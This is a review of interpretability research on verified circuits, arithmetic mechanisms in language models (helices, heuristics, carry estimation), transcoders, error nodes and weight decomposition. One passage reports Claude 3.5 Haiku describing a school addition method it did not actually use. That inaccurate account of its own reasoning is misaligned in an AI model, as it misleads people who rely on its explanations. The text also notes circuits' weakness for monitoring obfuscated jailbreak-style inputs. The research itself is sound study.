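Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs, then checks that the difference between their outputs never exceeds a set tolerance. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still complete the proof. For comparison, they ran the same search but tested the circuits only on sampled images.

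| Images | Sampled circuits that stay close under every small change | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

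The sampled search took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found could behave too differently from the network after a tiny change to an image. The proved circuits are guaranteed not to do this, and they are only slightly larger.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the signals from outside the circuit instead of varying the image. To pass, a circuit's output had to stay close to the network's for every set of outside signals that small changes to the images could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed. The search with a verifier again found circuits of similar size, and these all passed.

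Hadad and colleagues also rank four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest. Their example is a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, "x₁ XOR x₂", "x₁ XOR x₂" and 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, so it always equals x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
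| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

Components 1, 2 and 3 pass the second test because components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing just one of them changes the output. Removing both does no harm, but a search that tries only single removals would stop too early and report all three as necessary.

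Such a search does find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this. In the toy network, component 1 is faithful by itself, but components 1 and 2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the guarantee holds for tests that require robustness to changes in both the images and the outside signals.

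Finding the smallest faithful circuit of all takes more work. The researchers look for groups of components where every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group. The smallest set that includes a component from every group gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. If that set is itself faithful, it is the smallest possible faithful circuit.

Even the strongest kind of minimality does not identify the network's mechanism. In the toy network, one circuit consists of component 1 alone and another consists of components 2 and 4. Both reproduce every output and neither contains anything unnecessary, but they share no components.

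*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a search will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the examples it uses. The method leaves undecided any component for which it cannot guarantee this. The guarantee applies only to a particular set of examples and particular kinds of changes.

Network size remains the main obstacle to proofs about circuits. Hadad and colleagues used small image networks from a competition for verifiers, and treated whole image filters as single components in all but the digit network. They acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

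## How complete are accounts of arithmetic in language models?

In a network trained only to add, every component helps with addition, hinders it or does nothing. A general language model also uses its attention heads and neurons for grammar, facts and code. A component that an addition circuit omits may therefore belong to another task, and removing it can do harm unrelated to adding. For example, the model may no longer treat the prompt as a request for a sum.

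The model may also add in several ways at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models usually learn many mechanisms for a task, of widely varying quality. If several of them promote the right answer, removing one may have little effect.

Language models also get some sums wrong. Researchers usually exclude these errors by tracing circuits only on sums that the model gets right.

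### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion weights. They tested each on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Language models read and write text in units called tokens. All three models represent each number in these sums, including the answers, as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one step.

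Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is how far one counts before returning to the same point. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so they call the structure a helix. It has nine coordinates, one for the line and two (a cosine and a sine) for each circle.

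Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, ignoring full turns | What follows for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

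The line can separate 95 from 195. On the circle with period 100, 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could confuse them, but they are opposite each other on the circle with period 2.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number. They then replaced the activity at that number with the helix's prediction for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the model's actual activity for the original number, or only the part of it along the nine directions in which activity varied most. The table gives the best result in any layer:

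| Task | Actual activity | Helix | Nine strongest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Remainder of a after dividing by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so having nine coordinates to fit does not by itself explain the result. But the helix recovers only 66% for multiplication by 1.5 and 68% for the equation, even though solving the equation just requires repeating *a*. GPT-J's representation of a number must therefore contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

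Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J could add with the line alone. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a tiny error leads to the wrong answer.

### From the helix to the answer

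According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the prompt.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention heads.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few heads convert this helix into logits for the possible answers.

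They measured how much of the model's behaviour selected components could restore, and then how well formulas based on the helix could replace those components:

| What they kept or substituted | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 of 448 attention heads | 83.9% of the effect of all heads |
| Helix formulas for those 20 heads | Almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads |
| 11 of 28 MLP layers | 95% of the effect of all MLP layers |
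| About 1% of neurons (4,587) | Right answers on 80% of prompts |
| Helix formulas for the inputs to those neurons | About 75% of the neurons' performance |

Each formula is compared with the selected components rather than the whole model, so multiplying the percentages gives a better idea of coverage. The formulas for the heads recover about two thirds of the effect of all heads, and the formulas for the neurons give right answers on about 60% of prompts.

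Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, though they suspect that these layers use the trigonometric identities for adding angles. Nanda and colleagues left the same step unexplained in the MLP layer of their small network. The Pizza algorithm also turns waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b, so the evidence for a helix of the sum cannot show that GPT-J uses the Clock. That evidence supports the more general claim that GPT-J adds by combining positions on circles.

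The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the model's wrong numerical answers to addition problems, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Numbers that are 10 apart share the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and are only 36° apart on the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that the model wasn't failing to carry. They attribute the errors to the final step, in which the logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and also tend to be higher for smaller numbers.

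In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect on the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this model may use additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers up to 300. They argue that the models combine many simple rules, or heuristics, rather than memorising all the answers or following a single algorithm.

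For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it helps a little with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond if the first number is even, if the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or if both numbers are equal. The small contributions of these neurons add up, and no neuron determines the answer alone.

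Nikankin and colleagues first found a circuit for Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness score of 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. This circuit contains a few attention heads and every MLP layer in full, so the score does not measure how well they understood the neurons. The score uses the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the circuit gives the wrong answer.

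For each operation, about 1.5% of the neurons in 16 middle and late layers (200 per layer) were enough for a high score. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic.

The procedure counts how many sums fit a rule, takes the same number of sums that activate the neuron most strongly, and accepts the rule if the two sets overlap by at least 60%. This threshold is harder to reach by chance for rules that fit fewer sums. A tenth of all sums have a first number that ends in 8, so a neuron that responded at random would overlap with that rule by about 10%. Half of all sums have an even first number, so the same neuron would overlap with that rule by about 50%. The 91% therefore includes neurons that follow their rule closely and possibly some that hardly follow it.

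The ablation tests provide stronger evidence. Removing all neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other sums. In a second test, the researchers removed neurons belonging to the heuristics that should apply to each sum. Removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced Pythia-6.9B's accuracy to almost zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

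The account explains errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that too few heuristics would apply to the sums that Llama3-8B gets wrong, but on average more neurons applied to those sums than to the ones it gets right. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower for the wrong sums, so knowing only which heuristics applied would not be enough to predict which sums the model would get wrong.

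### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced its computations using a replacement model with 30 million units called features.

For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate another feature for a sum of about 92.
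- The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths give the right answer only when combined.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. Such intermediate features are necessary because a unit that only adds one signal from each number cannot detect a particular sum, such as 5. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of problems have the same total signal.

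When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The traced computation contained no such steps, so Claude's explanation was not evidence of how it had added the numbers.

The same feature was active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year can be calculated as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps compute the last digit in the original model as well.

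Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure covers all kinds of prompts, not just sums. Even for the prompts where the method worked, they say their findings describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The example therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add in this way, but not how often it does.

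### Do the accounts conflict?

The three accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave with period 10, and one that responds to a wide range of sums can follow part of a much longer wave. Claude's path for the last digit has the same role as the circle with period 10, and its path for the sum's size has the same role as the line and the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism.

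The accounts differ on whether the model represents the sum before producing an answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the middle layers build a representation of a + b and the later layers use it. A bag of independent heuristics does not need this step, because each heuristic can directly make suitable answers more likely.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) found strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B computes an intermediate sum when asked questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model seems to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months.

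To show this, Feucht and colleagues transferred part of the activity in layer 18 from a question about months to an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the number they expected, such as 14, or that number plus 100. When the model had answered the months question wrongly, the transferred activity still contained the correct sum in 63% of tests, so the mistake in those cases must have arisen when the model converted the number to a month. They did not investigate how the model does this conversion.

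They traced most of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer:

| Change to layer 18 | Accuracy on ordinary sums |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Remove the 28 neurons | 24% |
| Remove all other neurons in the layer | 86% |

Each neuron responds to a repeating pattern of inputs, much like a heuristic. The neurons also form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, their outputs add up to a point on a circle, and the angle of that point represents the sum. The same neurons therefore fit both the bag of heuristics account, which describes what they respond to individually, and the circle account, which describes what they compute together.

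The missing neurons probably have long periods, since most of the new errors at 86% occur when both numbers are large. The test also leaves the other layers intact, so it does not show that 28 neurons can add on their own.

This study also comes closer to explaining how a model combines two numbers. In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. For questions about months, days and hours, the two weighted sums in about 17 of the 28 neurons each respond to a different number. These neurons can therefore multiply a signal from one number directly by a signal from the other, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. In ordinary addition, however, both weighted sums respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate remains only partly explained.

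*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested whether models use the same neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. In three Llama models, the most important neurons overlapped across all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions.

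The researchers conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But they copied activity from layers where the answer can already be read off, so the transfer may simply have supplied the answer. The experiment shows that the shared neurons carry the answer in every format, but provides less evidence about how they compute it.

### Carrying and multiplication

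Most of these results concern models that write the whole answer as one token. *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026) shows that this format affects what models learn when they are trained from scratch to add. Models that had to split their answers into several tokens learned circular representations, because each token required a sum modulo 1,000. Models with single-token answers could solve the task in several ways, and what they learned varied with the training method.

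A model that writes a long answer in parts also has to carry between them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and tested whether the units circuit also handles carrying. In 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced this circuit's activity with its activity for 347 + 415 = 762, where the last digits add up to 12. The answer would become 572 if the circuit changed only the last digit, or 582 if it also carried the 1. They conclude that the model probably handles carrying elsewhere, so the digit circuits explain only part of the addition.

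In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carrying in Qwen3-4B. The model writes one digit at a time, starting from the left, so it has to estimate each carry before it writes the digits to the right. They propose that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The quantity for the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the model should carry 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so with the carry, the first digit of the answer is 6. A small error would not change the carry here, since 1.51 is far from both 1 and 2. If the true value were 0.95, an error of 0.05 could make the model carry 1 instead of 0.

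When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its errors fit this pattern. They were most common when the quantity was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. From the errors, Wen and colleagues estimated random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a true value of 0.95 would lead to an error about 16% of the time. Their formula explains 80% of the variation in the error rate.

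Wen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the sum of each column and the carry from the model's last layer. The classifiers' column sums combined with the true carries gave 96.0% of the digits correctly, but the true column sums combined with the classifiers' carries gave only 90.5%. The carry therefore seems to be the less reliable part of the computation. The researchers acknowledge that they have not located the full circuit, so although they can predict where errors occur, they do not know which components estimate the carry.

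These errors have a different cause from GPT-J's errors of 10, but the findings are compatible because GPT-J produced the whole answer in one step, while Qwen3-4B produced each digit separately.

Multiplication is less well explained than the other operations. Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads for it in Llama3-8B, compared with six for each of the others, and still got their lowest faithfulness score, 0.90. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) found an explicit representation of the carry in a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers in a suitable format. The paper suggests that large language models may lack a systematic method like this because their training data never required them to learn one.

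## What do studies of large models do with what they cannot explain?

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 by tracing the sum through a replacement model. A replacement model never matches the original exactly, so the researchers add the difference to the circuit as error nodes. These nodes represent unexplained computation, but without them the circuit would not reproduce the original's output.

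Researchers turned to replacement models because many neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes circuits hard to trace, because a readable concept typically corresponds to a combination of a great many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function.

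### From a layer to a graph

These studies use a transcoder, a wider layer that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input with only a few units, called features, active at a time. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and becomes active only if the result exceeds a threshold. The prediction is the sum of the active features' contributions. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction plus a sparsity penalty that grows with the features' activity.

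*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a small 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the paper used up to 30 million features, with 235 active at a time and an error of 21.7%.

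The replacement model uses the features in place of the MLP layers. When it runs on its own, errors in early layers distort the input to later ones. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. To exclude easy cases, the researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To trace a circuit on one prompt, studies of large models add back any part of a layer's output that the features fail to predict. If an entry in the real output is 10 and the features predict 8, an error node supplies the missing 2. The studies also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence for the circuit.

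The result is a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible answers. Each link shows how much one node directly contributes to another. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because the replacement model doesn't explain where the missing 2 comes from. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring such graphs, several groups have since built their own versions of the method for open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

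### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features:

- **The completeness score** is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the answer count for more.
- **The replacement score** is the share of the influence on the answer that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at an error node.

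Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its own input from the tokens and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 64%, because errors enter at both steps.

For a pair of graphs that the researchers present as representative, the scores were as follows:

| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
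|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 links |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 links |

The cross-layer transcoder seems to get a higher replacement score mainly because its graphs have shorter paths, though the path lengths come from a separate comparison. The two kinds of transcoder explain a single step almost equally well. If every node in the cross-layer graph gets 80% of its input from explained sources, a path of 2.3 links keeps about 60% of the influence (0.8 to the power of 2.3). With 78% and 3.7 links for the other transcoder, about 40% remains.

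Even these graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at 27 nodes. The published diagrams also leave out parts that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

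Neither score accounts for what the method holds fixed, including the attention weights. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct.

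The graphs also show only active features, but a model may give an answer because something has kept a feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find the "can't answer" features.

Sometimes error nodes make up so much of a circuit that little of it can be explained. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace how the model had recognised the request. This is a problem for using circuits to monitor models, because transcoders are likely to predict worst on unusual inputs, and monitoring may matter most on those inputs.

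### What the mismatch contains

Most research on the mismatch concerns sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations that it reads, while a transcoder predicts what a layer will do with them. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?*, a post on LessWrong, writes an activation as a sum of features plus an error term:

a = Σ xᵢdᵢ + ε

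Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, xᵢ is its activity and ε is the part that an error node holds.

The error ε has structure that the features fail to capture, so it cannot be dismissed as random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error and over 90% of the variation in its size. It also found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones.

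In the same year, Wes Gurnee tested how much the error affects a model's predictions. Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predictions about two to four and a half times as much as moving it by the same distance in a random direction. Most random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have little to do with what the model computes. The reconstruction's errors lie in directions the model uses more, so judging an error by its size underestimates its effect.

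The drop in performance can also look small or large depending on the scale used to measure it. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer typically reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Late in training, even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of compute, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparable figure for GPT-4, where inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features at one layer reduced performance to the level the model had reached after 10% of its training compute.

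These results may not apply to transcoders, whose errors come from predicting a computation. Ameisen and colleagues tested transcoder errors by changing a feature's activity in both the original model and the corrected replacement model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew with every further layer. An error node keeps a fixed value from one run, so it cannot change as the real unexplained computation would.

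### A small error and the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can also make almost no errors and still compute its result differently from the original layer. Olah built a toy example in which the original layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU neurons with opposite inputs for each number. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made one list, with 1 for its first three numbers and 0 for the rest, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that activated on this list and produced its whole output at once. The three features that should have handled the first three numbers also changed, so that they stayed inactive on this list. The original layer processes this list like any other, so a researcher who read the transcoder would find memorisation that is absent from the original.

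This happens because the sparsity penalty discourages active features, and the correct method needs three of them for the repeated list while the memorised one needs only one. Olah found that the tendency to memorise depended on the product of the list's frequency and the penalty's strength.

A simplified version shows how the two mechanisms differ. Suppose the memorising feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, applies ReLU and writes the result to the first three outputs. For 1, 1, 1, the sum is 3, so the feature returns the correct output of 1, 1, 1. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1, 1, but the feature returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 because all three outputs depend on the same sum.

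The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. For the first three numbers, the original's table has 1 for each input's effect on its own output and 0 everywhere else, while the memorising feature's table has 1 in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. Comparing full tables would take too much computation in a large model, but comparing how the transcoder and the original respond to small changes in random directions gives the same penalty on average.

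With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, though some of the remaining features were still slightly off. Olah also points out two problems. A transcoder could match the Jacobian using features that have large weights but are barely active, which would add little to the sparsity penalty. And if the original network uses superposition, its Jacobian contains side effects of neurons that help represent several concepts, so a transcoder that matched it perfectly would reproduce these side effects too. Olah presents the method as a preliminary idea that works in a toy problem.

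### Why cross-layer transcoders skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a second way the sparsity penalty favours the wrong mechanism. The LessWrong post about the same work explains why the paper's cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table instead of the network's real two-step computation.

The penalty depends on the length of a feature's output weights taken together. If a feature writes to four layers with weights of length 1 for each, their combined length is √4 = 2, while four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. An early feature that is already active can therefore write to later layers with little added penalty, so training favours this shortcut over a second set of features that would show the intermediate step.

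The researchers found signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers.

They also compared the two kinds of graph on the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. The word after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" is "sell". The per-layer graph showed features for the licence working together with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The general features were active on 11 of 20 newly written verb lists and on none of 20 other texts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested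 that the model simply looks the word up.

Nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so according to the post, the cross-layer graph could be right and the per-layer one could contain steps that don't exist. But the suppression experiment had a similar effect on an invented licence, which the model cannot have memorised. This is evidence that Gemma has a general mechanism for verb forms and that the cross-layer graph omits it.

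Ameisen and colleagues had already recognised the risk. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", their per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph merged into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but hides that Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. Their replacement score cannot distinguish a useful merger from a skipped step, because both shorten the path and raise the score.

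The post's preferred remedy is to penalize each layer's output weights separately, so that writing to four layers incurs a penalty of 4. One commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also make training take less compute.

### Splitting the weights instead

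Parameter decomposition avoids imitating the network by splitting its weights into parts that add up to the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also requires each part to be simple and the network to need as few parts as possible on any given input.

Bushnaq and colleagues developed the method further at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They split each weight matrix into parts that each detect one direction in the layer's input and write one direction to its output. A leftover matrix, equal to the original minus the sum of these parts, holds whatever they miss, and training keeps it small.

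With the leftover included, the parts always add up to the original weights, however bad the decomposition is. Requiring them to add up guarantees that the account contains every weight and that all the parts belong to the network under study, but not that any part corresponds to a step in the network's computation. A weight matrix can be split into parts in endlessly many ways, and treating the whole network as a single part would also meet the requirement.

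The method therefore relies mainly on its other requirements. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token. The model's output should stay the same when the researchers remove the unimportant parts in any combination, wholly or partly. Two parts that cancel each other out therefore both count as important, whereas a test that removed all the unimportant parts at once would miss them. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

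Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 available parts, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text without the leftover matrices. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
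|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts together describe the weights well, but using only the 205 that supposedly matter for a token gives a much weaker model. The parts classed as unimportant must therefore contribute a good deal to performance in combination. The 8% to 12% for a whole model still compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, where the autoencoder replaced only one layer, although the two models are hard to compare.

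The decomposition also only partly meets its strictest requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful removals and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, on a scale where 0 means no difference and removing every weight matrix gives about 67. The difference was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to the longer searches.

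Bushnaq and colleagues' method handles one problem better than transcoders do. Given more features, a transcoder tends to split a general feature into many specific ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature for "during" was active on all of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method eight times as much capacity, the number of parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features in their transcoders grew almost in proportion to capacity. The method also applies to attention layers, where it found parts that span several heads.

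When each method was trained in its usual way, the parts reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with a similar number of active units. This advantage disappeared when all methods were trained on the same objective. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing the work suggested that the method would also have trouble separating circuits that the network uses on every token, because it separates mechanisms by when the network needs them.

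### Back to the network's own neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early and had misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to a news report on the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

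Cammarata offers an alternative explanation, that neurons start with one meaning and gradually add related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call these meanings unrelated.

In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata considered each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, since they can have different roles. About 90% of these sides had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the difference may come from better tools or from how a role is defined. Cammarata says the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how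 many weak activations one includes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. The researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do, and tested these in two ways:

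- A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would become active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with predictions from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

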